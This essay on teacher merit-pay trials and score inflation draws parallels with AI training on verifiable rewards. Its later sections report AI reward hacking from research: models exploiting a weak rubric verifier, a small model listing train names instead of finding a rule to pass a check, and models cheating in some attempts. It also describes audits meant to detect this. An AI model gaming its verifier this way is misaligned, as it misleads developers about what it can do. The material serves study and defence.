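The Project on Incentives in Teaching (POINT) ran in the public schools of Nashville, Tennessee, from 2006 to 2009. The project's *Final Report* (Springer, Ballou and colleagues, 2012) describes it as a test of whether money alone would raise scores. In total, 296 of the district's middle-school mathematics teachers volunteered, about 70% of those eligible. Roughly half could earn bonuses, and the others formed the control group. The teachers received no extra training and decided for themselves what to change, if anything.

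The researchers compared each student's score with the state average for students who had scored the same the year before, then averaged the differences for each teacher. Teachers earned $5,000 if their average matched what the top fifth of the district's teachers had achieved in the past, and $15,000 if it matched the top 5%. They did not compete with each other, so all of them could have received the maximum. A teacher who also taught other subjects lost part of the bonus if students fell below the district's median in those subjects.

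Over three years, the project paid out more than $1.27 million, and about a third of the eligible teachers received at least one bonus. Students of eligible teachers scored 0.04 SD higher than the control group's, with a standard error of 0.02. Springer and colleagues classed this as no effect, but it is almost exactly the average effect for American programs in *Teacher Merit Pay*, which Pham and colleagues call positive and statistically significant. The conclusions differ because 26 studies together can measure a small effect more precisely than a single trial can. POINT's results do rule out a gain nearly as large as the one in Andhra Pradesh.

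The first year was a weak test because the teachers' union did not approve the project until January and students took the exam in April. But the estimate rose only from 0.03 to 0.05 SD in the following years. Half the teachers had left the experiment by the end, mostly because they had changed jobs or no longer taught enough mathematics students. Control teachers left more often, which could have distorted the comparison, but adjusting for this barely changed the result.

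Fifth grade was an exception, with students of teachers in the bonus group scoring 0.18 SD higher in the second year and 0.20 SD higher in the third. Springer and colleagues could not detect the advantage a year later, when these students finished sixth grade. For the students from the third year, they estimated a remaining lead of 0.08 to 0.09 SD with a standard error of about 0.08, so the advantage could have disappeared entirely or shrunk by only about half.

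Many fifth-grade teachers taught the same children several subjects and could have moved time into mathematics, but their students' scores in science and social studies also rose, by about 0.15 SD in the third year. Springer told Education Week (2010) that the fifth-grade result was really puzzling.

In surveys, more than 80% of the teachers eligible for bonuses agreed that they had already been working as effectively as they could. In the first year, 87% disagreed that they had changed their teaching because of the experiment, as did 76% in the third year. They reported using test-preparation materials and planning with colleagues more than the control group did, but few other differences. The bonus seems to have had little effect on scores mainly because teachers changed so little about how they taught.

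### Bonuses that teachers might have to return

Fryer and colleagues tested a teacher bonus based on loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losing a sum of money than about gaining it. They ran the trial from 2010 to 2012 in nine schools in Chicago Heights, a low-income district south of Chicago. Some teachers received money at the start of the year and had to return some or all of it if their students did not improve enough. Others received a conventional bonus at the end. The same pay-for-percentile scheme set the final payment for both groups, so teachers with the same results ended up with the same amount.

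In the first year, advance payment raised mathematics scores by 0.23 SD and the conventional bonus raised them by 0.10 SD. In the second year, neither had any effect. With both years combined, the estimate for advance payment was 0.124 SD (standard error 0.056). The estimate for the conventional bonus was 0.051 SD, which was too small to distinguish from zero and close to the American average for mathematics.

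Some teachers and students had switched groups between the years, which may have blurred the comparison. But Fryer and colleagues also acknowledge that the first year's result may not replicate. They found that teachers who had been paid in advance seemed to remain more effective over the next five years, by 0.167 SD, although the standard error was 0.112, so this could be chance.

Later work has not settled whether advance payment is better. Brownback and Sadoff gave community-college instructors in Indiana advance bonuses and found that exam scores rose by 0.2 SD compared with no bonus. They did not test bonuses paid afterward, so their trial doesn't show whether paying in advance helps. Fryer and colleagues cite studies outside schools in which the prospect of a loss made people work harder, others in which it made little difference, and a 2021 study by Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank in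 which it made performance worse.

People are loss-averse, but presenting a reward as a loss would not change the standard training of an AI agent. If every attempt started with 1 point and lost it on failure, passing attempts would still end with 1 and failing ones with 0, as they would if they earned the point by passing, so the update would be identical. GRPO would also make the same update if passing attempts earned 0 and failing ones −1, because it uses only each reward's distance from the group's average.

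### Low effort, missing skills, confusing schemes and small bonuses

Small bonuses alone are unlikely to explain weak results. Teachers in the Nashville trial could earn up to $15,000 and hardly responded, while an average bonus of 3% of pay was enough to raise scores in Andhra Pradesh. The Nashville targets were not plainly out of reach either. Springer and colleagues calculated that about half of the teachers without bonuses could have reached the lowest target if their students had answered two or three more questions correctly on a test of about 55 questions. Bonus size may still matter in other schemes. Pham and colleagues found larger effects where bonuses exceeded 7.5% of pay, and in Andhra Pradesh teachers with higher salaries, for whom the same bonus was a smaller share of pay, responded less. But those teachers also had more experience, and programs with large bonuses may differ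 from others in other ways. None of the three trials tested the effect of bonus size by varying it at random.

Low starting effort explains more of the difference between countries. A national survey in India had found 25% of primary-school teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. A bonus there could lead to much more work, whereas most teachers in Nashville thought they were already doing all they could. Trials also raised scores in China and Kenya, which fits this explanation, though the gains in Kenya did not extend beyond the rewarded test. However, countries differ in far more than effort, and no trial has assigned teachers a high or low effort norm. Low starting effort also does not guarantee that a bonus will work. Fryer and colleagues note that schemes in developing countries have done less well when policymakers ran them instead of researchers, citing one in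 Pakistan.

Some teachers may want the bonus but not know how to earn it. In Andhra Pradesh, the bonus raised test scores by an additional 0.14 SD for each step up in teacher training, on a four-level scale from no training to a master's degree in education. In schools without bonuses, better-trained teachers did no better than others. This suggests that training gave teachers skills they used only when they had a reason to. However, the researchers randomly assigned the bonuses but not the training, so other differences between better-trained teachers and their colleagues may explain the result.

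Pham and colleagues also found larger effects in programs that combined bonuses with professional development. In a 2020 announcement by K-State, Nguyen's university at the time, Nguyen said results were more positive when teachers had opportunities to grow and trusted their evaluations. Lack of skill seems a weaker explanation for the Nashville result, because scores there rose in both groups during the trial. The district also offered mathematics coaching, but teachers who could earn bonuses did not use it significantly more than those who couldn't.

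The evidence on confusing schemes is the thinnest. Neal has argued that many American schemes either reward whole schools, as New York's did without success, or use formulas too obscure for teachers to respond to. The Andhra Pradesh formula was simple, and staff visited every school to explain it. But Chicago Heights used a more complicated method, ranking students against similar students elsewhere, and still had a good first year. In Nashville, the problem seems to have been disagreement more than confusion. Teachers rejected the idea that colleagues who earned bonuses were better teachers, or that those who earned none needed to improve. None of the three trials explained the same scheme well to some teachers and badly to others, which would have tested the effect of confusion.

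Misunderstanding the scheme is also a problem specific to humans, because RLVR changes a model's policy whether or not the model can describe its reward. A formula too obscure for a teacher to follow can still train a model if it gives different attempts different scores.

### Whether training adds ability or draws it out

A bonus can lead teachers to use skills they already have, but it does not teach them new ones. Researchers have asked whether the same is true of RLVR. Ye and colleagues' reported coding gains do not answer this question, because a model can solve more tasks either by learning something new or by becoming more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

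Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

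A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of which problems it can solve at all.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises the rate to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

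Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with RLVR did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems before training than after, given 128 attempts at each. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

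With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. On a harder competition, they found at least one for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The sample is small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, since a program is unlikely to pass a whole test suite by luck.

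This pattern arises because RLVR can reinforce only what the model produces. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Strengthening the most common successful approaches can also make the model less likely to use rare ones that would have solved other problems. Yue and colleagues tried making the trained models' answers more varied, which helped a little but did not close the gap. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, raised success at every number of attempts.

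Other researchers have disputed the conclusion. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that some replied that RLVR does improve reasoning if researchers judge the whole solution instead of only the final answer. Lucky guesses among the original model's many attempts can make it look more capable on pass@k than it is. Others reported that longer and more carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would overtake the original model. Their experiments used modestly sized, openly available models and mostly tested single answers, so they do not set a limit for agents that act over many steps or for much larger training runs.

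Cai and colleagues then tested their own method for overcoming the limit on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 percentage points, consistent with the earlier finding. Their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models and also raised pass@1.

The method has three steps, which were run three times. First, the model made 256 attempts at each training problem, to show which ones it solved easily, rarely or never. Then it was trained on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it had solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it. Finally, it was trained with ordinary GRPO on problems hard enough to teach it something at its current level, but not so hard that every attempt would fail.

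This is good evidence that a model can move beyond its original range when training includes reinforcement learning. It does not show that the reward alone is enough, because the method also supplied outside solutions, and the comparison with ordinary RLVR does not separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of choosing better problems. Most likely, the solutions introduced new approaches and the reward trained the model to use them reliably.

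Similarly, bonuses in the teacher trials had a larger effect where teachers had better training or received professional development. But a teacher who wants a bonus can look for new methods, for example by asking a colleague or taking a course. In ordinary RLVR, a model learns only from its own attempts, so training cannot reward a skill that never appears in them. Developers therefore have more reason than school systems to supply the missing skill.

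Drawing out existing ability is still valuable. A person who asks a model a question gets one answer, so raising pass@1 from 26% to 42% makes that answer correct much more often. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is useful mainly to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded, usually with a verifier.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training on checkable outcomes would produce such a gap if the skills it strengthens carry over only partly to other work. In Andhra Pradesh, paying teachers for progress in mathematics and Telugu also raised scores in science and social studies, but those subjects depend directly on reading and calculation. Open-ended work such as choosing a research question may depend less on the skills that this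 training strengthens.

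## Gains confined to the rewarded test

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) ran a randomized trial of a prize scheme for teachers in western Kenya. Teachers there were absent nearly as often as in Andhra Pradesh, and the scheme raised the score that determined the prizes by almost as much. Other outcomes measured in the trial show that most of the rise came from getting more students to sit the exam.

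### Prizes for teachers in western Kenya

International Child Support, a Dutch charity, ran the scheme in 1998 and 1999. A random draw selected 50 primary schools from 100 that the education ministry considered particularly in need of help, and the other 50 served as the comparison group. The prizes were household goods, which the charity thought more acceptable than cash. They ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth about $26 for fourth prize to a suit worth about $51 for first prize, or 21–43% of a typical month's salary, similar to the annual bonuses in most American schemes. Schools could win by having the highest scores or by improving the most. Of the 50 schools, 24 won, and every teacher of grades 4 to 8 in a winning school received the same prize.

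The charity scored schools by the government's district exams, which covered seven subjects. To stop schools from keeping weak students away, it counted every student enrolled when the scheme began. Students who missed the exams received 15 out of 100 in each of the six multiple-choice subjects, less than the 25 they could expect from guessing, and zero in English, which required an essay.

By the second year, schools in the scheme scored 0.215 SD higher than the comparison schools on this formula. Their students were also 7 percentage points more likely to take the exams, which cost families about $2. Dropout rates did not change, so the additional exam-takers were already enrolled. Participation in the charity's separate exams, which were free and had no prizes attached, hardly differed between the two groups of schools.

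Glewwe and colleagues calculated how much each change contributed to the gain on the formula:

participation: 0.070 × (38 − 12.9) ÷ 12.2 = 0.144 SD

exam scores: 0.59 × 0.136 = 0.080 SD

Students who took the exams scored 38 on average, while absent students were counted as scoring 12.9, the average of six scores of 15 and one of zero. One standard deviation (SD) was 12.2 points. The 59% of students who took the exams scored 0.136 SD higher than students in the comparison schools, which contributes 0.080 SD to the estimated gain. Higher participation contributes another 0.144 SD, or 64% of the 0.224 SD total, which is close to the measured gain.

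The charity had hoped the penalty for absence would also reduce dropouts. But the formula rewarded persuading an enrolled student to take the exams as much as bringing back one who had left school, which was surely harder. Even a student who guessed every answer would add about 10 points in each multiple-choice subject.

### Telling broad gains from narrow ones

The other third of the gain came from higher exam scores, which could reflect either learning or exam technique. Glewwe and colleagues distinguished the two by comparing outcomes that better teaching should improve with outcomes that a teacher could improve with less effort. Their method works for any outcome-based reward, as long as the designer also measures outcomes that don't affect the reward.

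| What to measure | What broad learning would produce | Result in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| The reward formula | A gain | 0.215 SD higher |
| Taking the rewarded exam | Little change | 7 points more likely |
| Dropping out | A fall | No change |
| A rewarded and an unrewarded exam | Gains on both | 0.14 SD higher on the rewarded exam, about zero on the other |
| Different question formats | Similar gains | Larger gain on multiple-choice questions |
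| Different subjects | Gains in most subjects | Largest gain where memorization matters most |
| Results after the reward ends | A lasting gain | Formula gain gone, exam gain uncertain |
| The teachers' work | Better attendance, more homework | Neither, but more test preparation |

No single row is conclusive. The gap between gains on the charity's exam and on the government exams looks large, but Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out that it arose by chance. The exams also differed in more than their rewards. In the second year, the charity's exam covered only English and mathematics, mostly with fill-in questions, while the government exams covered seven subjects, mostly with multiple-choice questions. In the first year, when both used multiple choice, the gains were almost identical at about 0.05 SD, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The later gap may therefore reflect the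 change of format as well as teachers' growing familiarity with the scheme.

The comparison of question formats is cleaner because it comes from a single English exam. Students in the prize schools were more likely to answer correctly, by 3.6 percentage points on hard multiple-choice questions and 2.2 points on fill-in questions. Only the multiple-choice gain was statistically significant. Teachers in preparation sessions told students never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, which would produce this pattern. But the exam had only four hard multiple-choice questions, so this evidence is limited.

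The evidence on teachers' work is stronger. Headmasters in the prize schools were 7.4 percentage points more likely to report preparation sessions outside normal hours, which typically took five hours a week in term and 25 in the holidays. Unannounced visits showed no improvement in teacher attendance. Students reported no more homework than in the comparison schools, although 75% of the teachers interviewed said they had assigned more because of the prizes. This contradiction calls for some caution about the evidence of extra classes in Andhra Pradesh, which also came from interviews with teachers.

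The year after the prizes ended, the formula gain fell to 0.026 SD and exam participation returned to the level of the comparison schools. Students in the prize schools still scored about 0.08 SD higher on the government exams, more than half the earlier gain, but the standard error was 0.07. Glewwe and colleagues say they cannot reject either full retention or no retention. Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, concluded that the preparation sessions had not produced lasting improvements even in test-taking skills, but the data are less clear than his conclusion suggests.

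There was also no sign that the prizes harmed learning. Teachers seem to have added preparation sessions without cutting back on ordinary lessons, so they avoided the harmful switch from teaching to drilling that is possible in the multitask model. The sessions may even have given poor children preparation that richer children already had. But secondary school places were limited, so a student who got in through better exam technique took another student's place.

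### Score inflation on American state tests

Most of the evidence on score inflation comes from American state tests, and Kentucky is one of the starkest cases. From 1992, the state paid bonuses to the teachers of any school whose results beat a target. Glewwe and colleagues cite an estimate by Koretz (2002), in *Limitations in the Use of Achievement Tests as Measures of Educators' Productivity*, that the scheme raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the rewarded test but by much less on another test. Scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the test usually used to check such gains, rose only modestly between 1992 and 1996, and Neal notes that the rise was no faster than national trends would predict.

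A gain of 0.5 SD would be extraordinary for a statewide program. If Kentucky's students had really learned that much more, their NAEP scores should also have risen relative to the rest of the country's. The comparison is not an experiment, and the two tests did not cover identical material, but differences in coverage would have to be very large to explain such a gap between the gains on the two tests.

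Koretz told Education Week (2008) that employers and university teachers will not reword problems to match the state test a student knows. A gain is real only if the student can also handle unfamiliar questions. Teachers in two Arizona districts responded to high-stakes tests by assigning less writing and having students find mistakes in prepared passages instead. As Neal points out, this makes sense as preparation for a standardized test but probably harmed students' writing.

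Gains sometimes extend beyond the rewarded test. After North Carolina introduced school bonuses, proficiency in mathematics rose on both the state test and the NAEP, while gains in reading appeared mainly on the state test. In Chicago, after schools came under pressure to raise scores, eighth-graders improved on a low-stakes test, but third- and sixth-graders did not. In a trial in Tanzania, gains were larger on a rewarded test than on an unrewarded one. Designers therefore can't correct rewarded scores by a fixed amount, because the same scheme may produce real learning in one subject or grade and inflated scores in another.

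### Whether students simply try harder

Scores on two tests might also differ because students try harder on the one that counts. Koretz and Béguin consider this a smaller problem for comparing trends than for comparing scores in a single year. If students never take an audit test seriously, their scores will be too low every year, but the change from one year to the next can still be accurate. For example, if poor effort always lowers the average by 10 points, a true rise from 50 to 55 will appear as a rise from 40 to 45.

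Student effort can explain a growing gap only if it changes. Students might try harder on the rewarded test once the bonuses arrive, since their teachers now have a reason to tell them that it matters. That would inflate scores without harming anyone's education, whereas coaching and neglect of untested topics take time away from better teaching. The two explanations therefore have different policy implications, even though the higher scores don't reflect learning in either case.

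A comparison within one test can help show whether greater effort explains a gain. The difference between multiple-choice and fill-in questions in Kenya came from a single exam with no prizes attached, so students' motivation was presumably much the same for both. Koretz and Béguin proposed building such comparisons into the rewarded test. Some added questions would cover important material that the test usually omits, and others would present familiar material in an unfamiliar style. If students improved on the usual questions but not on these, greater effort would be an unlikely explanation. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier research had already found inflation. The added questions worked as expected in many cases.

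### Separate tests for pay and for progress

Neal wants to completely separate the tests used to measure achievement from those used to set teachers' pay. Reused questions are only one reason a test is easy to coach for. A standard handbook advises making the reused questions a miniature version of the whole test, which makes last year's test a better guide to this year's. Testing agencies also try out new questions and keep those that rank students consistently, so question writers learn to imitate the styles that survive. Neal argues that these practices make scores more reliable when nothing depends on them, but encourage coaching when teachers' pay depends on the scores.

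His solution is to use two tests. One would keep the standard design and measure students' progress, with no consequences for teachers. The other would determine pay, using new questions every year in formats that teachers could not predict. Nobody could compare scores on the pay test from one year to the next, but a pay scheme can work by ranking students who took the same test.

The proposal should make coaching much less profitable, but a pay test in mathematics and reading would still give teachers a reason to neglect music or science. Students would also have to make an effort on the progress test even though it carried no consequences, and Neal acknowledges that two tests never match exactly in content. He presents the idea as a research agenda. The contrast between Kenya and India loosely fits the idea, since the Kenyan prizes depended on long-established government exams, while the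 researchers in Andhra Pradesh wrote new ones. Neal suggests that familiar exams made coaching more worthwhile in Kenya, but he calls this speculative.

### Training a model on a rubric

AI developers can have two verifiers grade the same answer, which is rarely possible in a school trial. Any difference between the grades then comes from the grading, because the model made only one attempt.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to open-ended questions in medicine and science. No test suite can check such answers, so each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model, the verifier, judged each criterion separately. The reward was the weight of the criteria met as a fraction of the rubric's total weight.

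The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong verifier. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were never used in the reward.

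With the weak verifier, the training reward climbed steeply and was highest at or near the end of training. The panel's reward rose much less, leveled off and then began to fall. With the strong verifier, the two curves stayed close together. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at what the model had learned most recently. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit and calculated:

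exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits.

If the verifier credited ten more criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejected four of them, the rate would be 40%.

| Exploitation rate | Weak verifier, from start to end | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

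A rise in these rates does not by itself show that the model is exploiting the verifier more. Any verifier that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some new criteria even if the model hasn't changed, and those mistakes will make up a growing share of new credits as real improvements run out.

Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, support the stronger conclusion. The model trained with the weak medical verifier reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving to the end. A developer watching only the weak verifier's reward would have seen no reason to stop training. The study included only one training run per combination of field and verifier, but the weak medical verifier produced a similar rise in the exploitation rate with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

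### When the rubric itself is incomplete

A better verifier can only apply the rubric more accurately. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher on how schools prepare students for rubric-graded tests: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem in their models. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on their being correct or avoiding something undesirable.

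The panel compared answers from before and after training with the strong medical verifier. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 points for factual correctness and almost three for concision. Overall quality fell about twice as much after training with the weak verifier, so better verification reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

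This decline did not show up on HealthBench, where the same model's score was still rising at the end of training. Like the training rubric, HealthBench grades answers by a list of criteria, and about three-quarters of its weight rewards including something. It could detect mistakes in applying a rubric, but it shared the training rubric's main weakness. The judgments made without a rubric also came from AI models, which may have their own biases, for example about length. Still, the same panel reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubrics, so the audit format matters.

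### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A program that checks answers exactly can be just as exploitable if it checks too little. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that described the cars of several trains and labeled each train eastbound or westbound. The model had to write a general rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

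An ordinary verifier checks whether a model's rule gives every train the right label. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name (train 0, train 3, and so on) instead of finding a rule. Helff and colleagues therefore checked each answer again after renaming the trains and cars but leaving their colors and other features unchanged. The renaming makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a rule about red cars. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check and failed the second one.

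On 1,000 puzzles of increasing difficulty, GPT-5 used only 4 shortcuts, but GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used 368. On the hardest quarter, nano found a genuine rule for 3% of the puzzles and took a shortcut on 74%, so the ordinary verifier would have marked about 77% as solved. Some shortcuts looked like general rules but had the names of individual cars hidden in the formula. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at the highest.

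Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, but comparing different models does not establish that RLVR was the cause. None of the eight models they classified as trained without RLVR used shortcuts, but neither did two of the RLVR models, both from the openly released Olmo family. A single model, nano, accounted for nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI's models were trained.

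Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with the ordinary verifier and the other with the renaming check. In the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept climbing while the reward from the renaming check leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the copy trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

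The only intended difference between the runs was the verifier, so the result strongly suggests the ordinary check caused the shortcuts. The renaming check could still miss a shortcut in which the model describes each eastbound train by its exact combination of features instead of its name, because that description would still work after the renaming. Testing the rule on new trains would catch this shortcut.

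### Keeping an audit useful

Developers should therefore keep at least one measure of the true goal out of training and track whether the gap between it and the reward grows. Growth matters more than the size of the gap at any one time, because one measure may be harder than the other. The held-out measure should also have a different format from the reward, since a second copy of the same test suite or rubric will have the same omissions.

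Developers can make similar versions of most of the Kenyan comparisons when they train AI. They can test a model in other formats and on other subjects, or read its work directly, as Helff and colleagues did when they found supposed rules that were only lists. Testing again after the reward ends is less useful, because a model keeps its shortcuts unless further training changes them, while a student may forget what a teacher drilled.

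Without an audit, the problem may go unnoticed. In simulations with a small neural network, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the verifier's acceptance rate rising while the share of correct answers falls, because training rewards correct answers and accepted errors alike. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an exact verifier scored every attempt while the model trained on a flawed one, so the gap between their scores was visible at each step. Comparing the flawed verifiers with the exact one before training also helped predict how each run would go wrong.

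An audit is no longer independent once it helps determine the reward. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2003) noted in *Teacher Incentives*, an earlier version of the Kenyan study, that researchers can tell teaching from test preparation, at least if the results are not tied to pay. If the charity had also given prizes for its own exam, teachers would have had a reason to drill fill-in questions, and the exam would have been less useful as a check.

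Using an audit in the reward can still be worthwhile. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes a method that gives every attempt a basic check and sends some of those that pass to a stronger verifier, whose findings change the reward. The researchers began with models that cheated in about a quarter of their attempts. On programming tasks, they suppressed the cheating with half as many strong checks by starting with tasks on which few attempts passed. But because the stronger verifier was now part of the training signal, a separate measure would be needed to tell whether the model had learned to exploit it too.

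Developers can also bias an audit's results by using it to choose between models, even if it isn't part of the reward. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good models, and the audit measures each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 point. On average, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high, because the developer has picked the luckiest measurement. Similarly, if a developer chose to stop training at the step where the panel's reward peaked, the panel's score at that step would tend to be slightly too high. A fair estimate would have to come from a measure not used in the choice.

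## Changing the measurement instead of the result

A teacher who corrects students' answer sheets after an exam raises the score without changing what the students can do, and so does a school that keeps its weakest students out of the average. Drilling for the exam at least changes what students can do on exam day. In the multitask model, tampering with the measurement is an activity that adds a lot to the score and nothing to learning. It takes so little time that it need not displace any lessons, but it misleads parents and officials about which students need help.

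Most evidence on tampering in schools comes from accountability systems, in which low scores have consequences for schools or students, not from trials of teacher pay. Pay trials with outside examiners, like the one in Andhra Pradesh, can't show what teachers would do for a bonus if they handled the answer sheets themselves.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Every May, elementary students in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. School staff collected the answer sheets, erased stray marks, darkened faint answers and sent the sheets to the district's central office. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for staff who had also changed answers or given them to students. They had individual students' answers from more than 40,000 classes in grades 3 to 7, from 1993 to 2000.

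Their method combines two signs of cheating. One is a large gain that disappears the following year, because altered answers leave no knowledge behind. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 to 1 against others in the same grade, subject and year, and calculated:

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

If a class's gain ranks at 0.95 this year and the same students' gain ranks at 0.10 next year, the fluctuation is 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If their gain ranks at 0.95 in both years, the fluctuation is only about 0.91.

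The other sign is an unlikely pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt used each student's background and other test scores to estimate how likely that student was to choose each answer, then searched every class for the least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions. They also measured how similar the students' answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether students missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

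Neither sign proves cheating, because a class can have a lucky year and students taught the same lessons may make the same mistakes. The evidence was how often the two signs occurred together. In most classes they were almost unrelated, but large fluctuations became sharply more common among classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the ordinary trend to these classes and counted the excess as cheating. For example, if the trend predicted large fluctuations in 10 of 100 highly suspicious classes and 30 had them, they would estimate that 20 classes had cheated.

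Cheating affected an estimated 1.1–2.1% of classes on any one test. The exam had one reading test and three mathematics tests, and each year cheating affected about 4–5% of classes on at least one of them.

The true rate of cheating was probably higher, because the detection method missed many simulated cases. Jacob and Levitt altered real answers on a computer to imitate a cheating teacher. When they corrected six consecutive answers for half the class, the method detected fewer than 60% of cases, and when they corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, it detected only 4%. False accusations were rare, with the method flagging 2% of simulated good teachers who had raised half the class's scores by six questions.

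Cheating also increased when the stakes rose. From 1996, the district put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading. It also began to hold back students in some grades who scored below a minimum. In classes one standard deviation below average, these two policies raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points respectively, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Cheating did not change significantly in classes one standard deviation above average. These were weak incentives for an individual teacher, since neither policy affected pay and the district did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years.

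Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Teachers whose classes combined two grades were 65% less likely to cheat, probably because the two grades took tests with different answers. Teachers who gave the exam to their own students were about 50% more likely to cheat. But the rules let teachers test their own students only in third grade, so other differences between grades may explain part of the gap.

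### Retesting suspected classes

Arne Duncan, who ran the district, read this research and invited Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for retesting in 2002. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the results. Specially trained staff from the central office gave 117 classes a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the original and kept the answer sheets under close guard. The following year's scores did not exist yet, so Jacob and Levitt chose the suspected classes by their answer patterns and that year's gains. They also included classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns, and some chosen at random.

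| Classes | Reading gain since 2001, original test | Reading gain since 2001, retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| No large gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Picked at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the retest, the most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points in mathematics. The classes with large gains and ordinary answers lost 3.3 points in mathematics and nothing in reading. A typical student gains about 15 points a year. Students may have tried less hard because they knew the retest would not count, but that should have lowered scores in every group.

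Nobody would notice the cheating in the second row by looking for big gains, because these students had learned about half as much as usual and the altered answers made their progress look normal.

The retests also confirmed that the method missed some cases. Anonymous tips led the district to retest four classes that Jacob and Levitt would not otherwise have chosen, and reading scores in those classes fell by 6.8 points.

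The district opened investigations into 29 classes. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, the district fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. Before then, it had retested about 100 classes a year but almost never punished anyone. Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 classes cheated each year but knew of only one case of discipline in the previous decade, so a cheating teacher's chance of punishment was around one in 2,000.

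Administrators had probably organized the cheating at two or more Chicago schools. The problem was much larger in Atlanta, where state investigators reported in 2011 that they had found cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined and implicated 178 educators, including 38 principals. A school cannot reliably supervise its own exam if its principal is taking part in the cheating.

### Removing students from the count

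A school can also raise its average by excluding low-scoring students from it. In Florida, the scores of students in some special-education programs did not count towards the school's results. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) followed students in six large counties as the state introduced a new test in 1996, and found that schools became significantly more likely to reclassify poor and previously low-scoring students as disabled. The change was concentrated in low-income schools close to failing the state's standard, which suggests that many schools were trying to protect their ratings, although some of these students may have needed the extra support.

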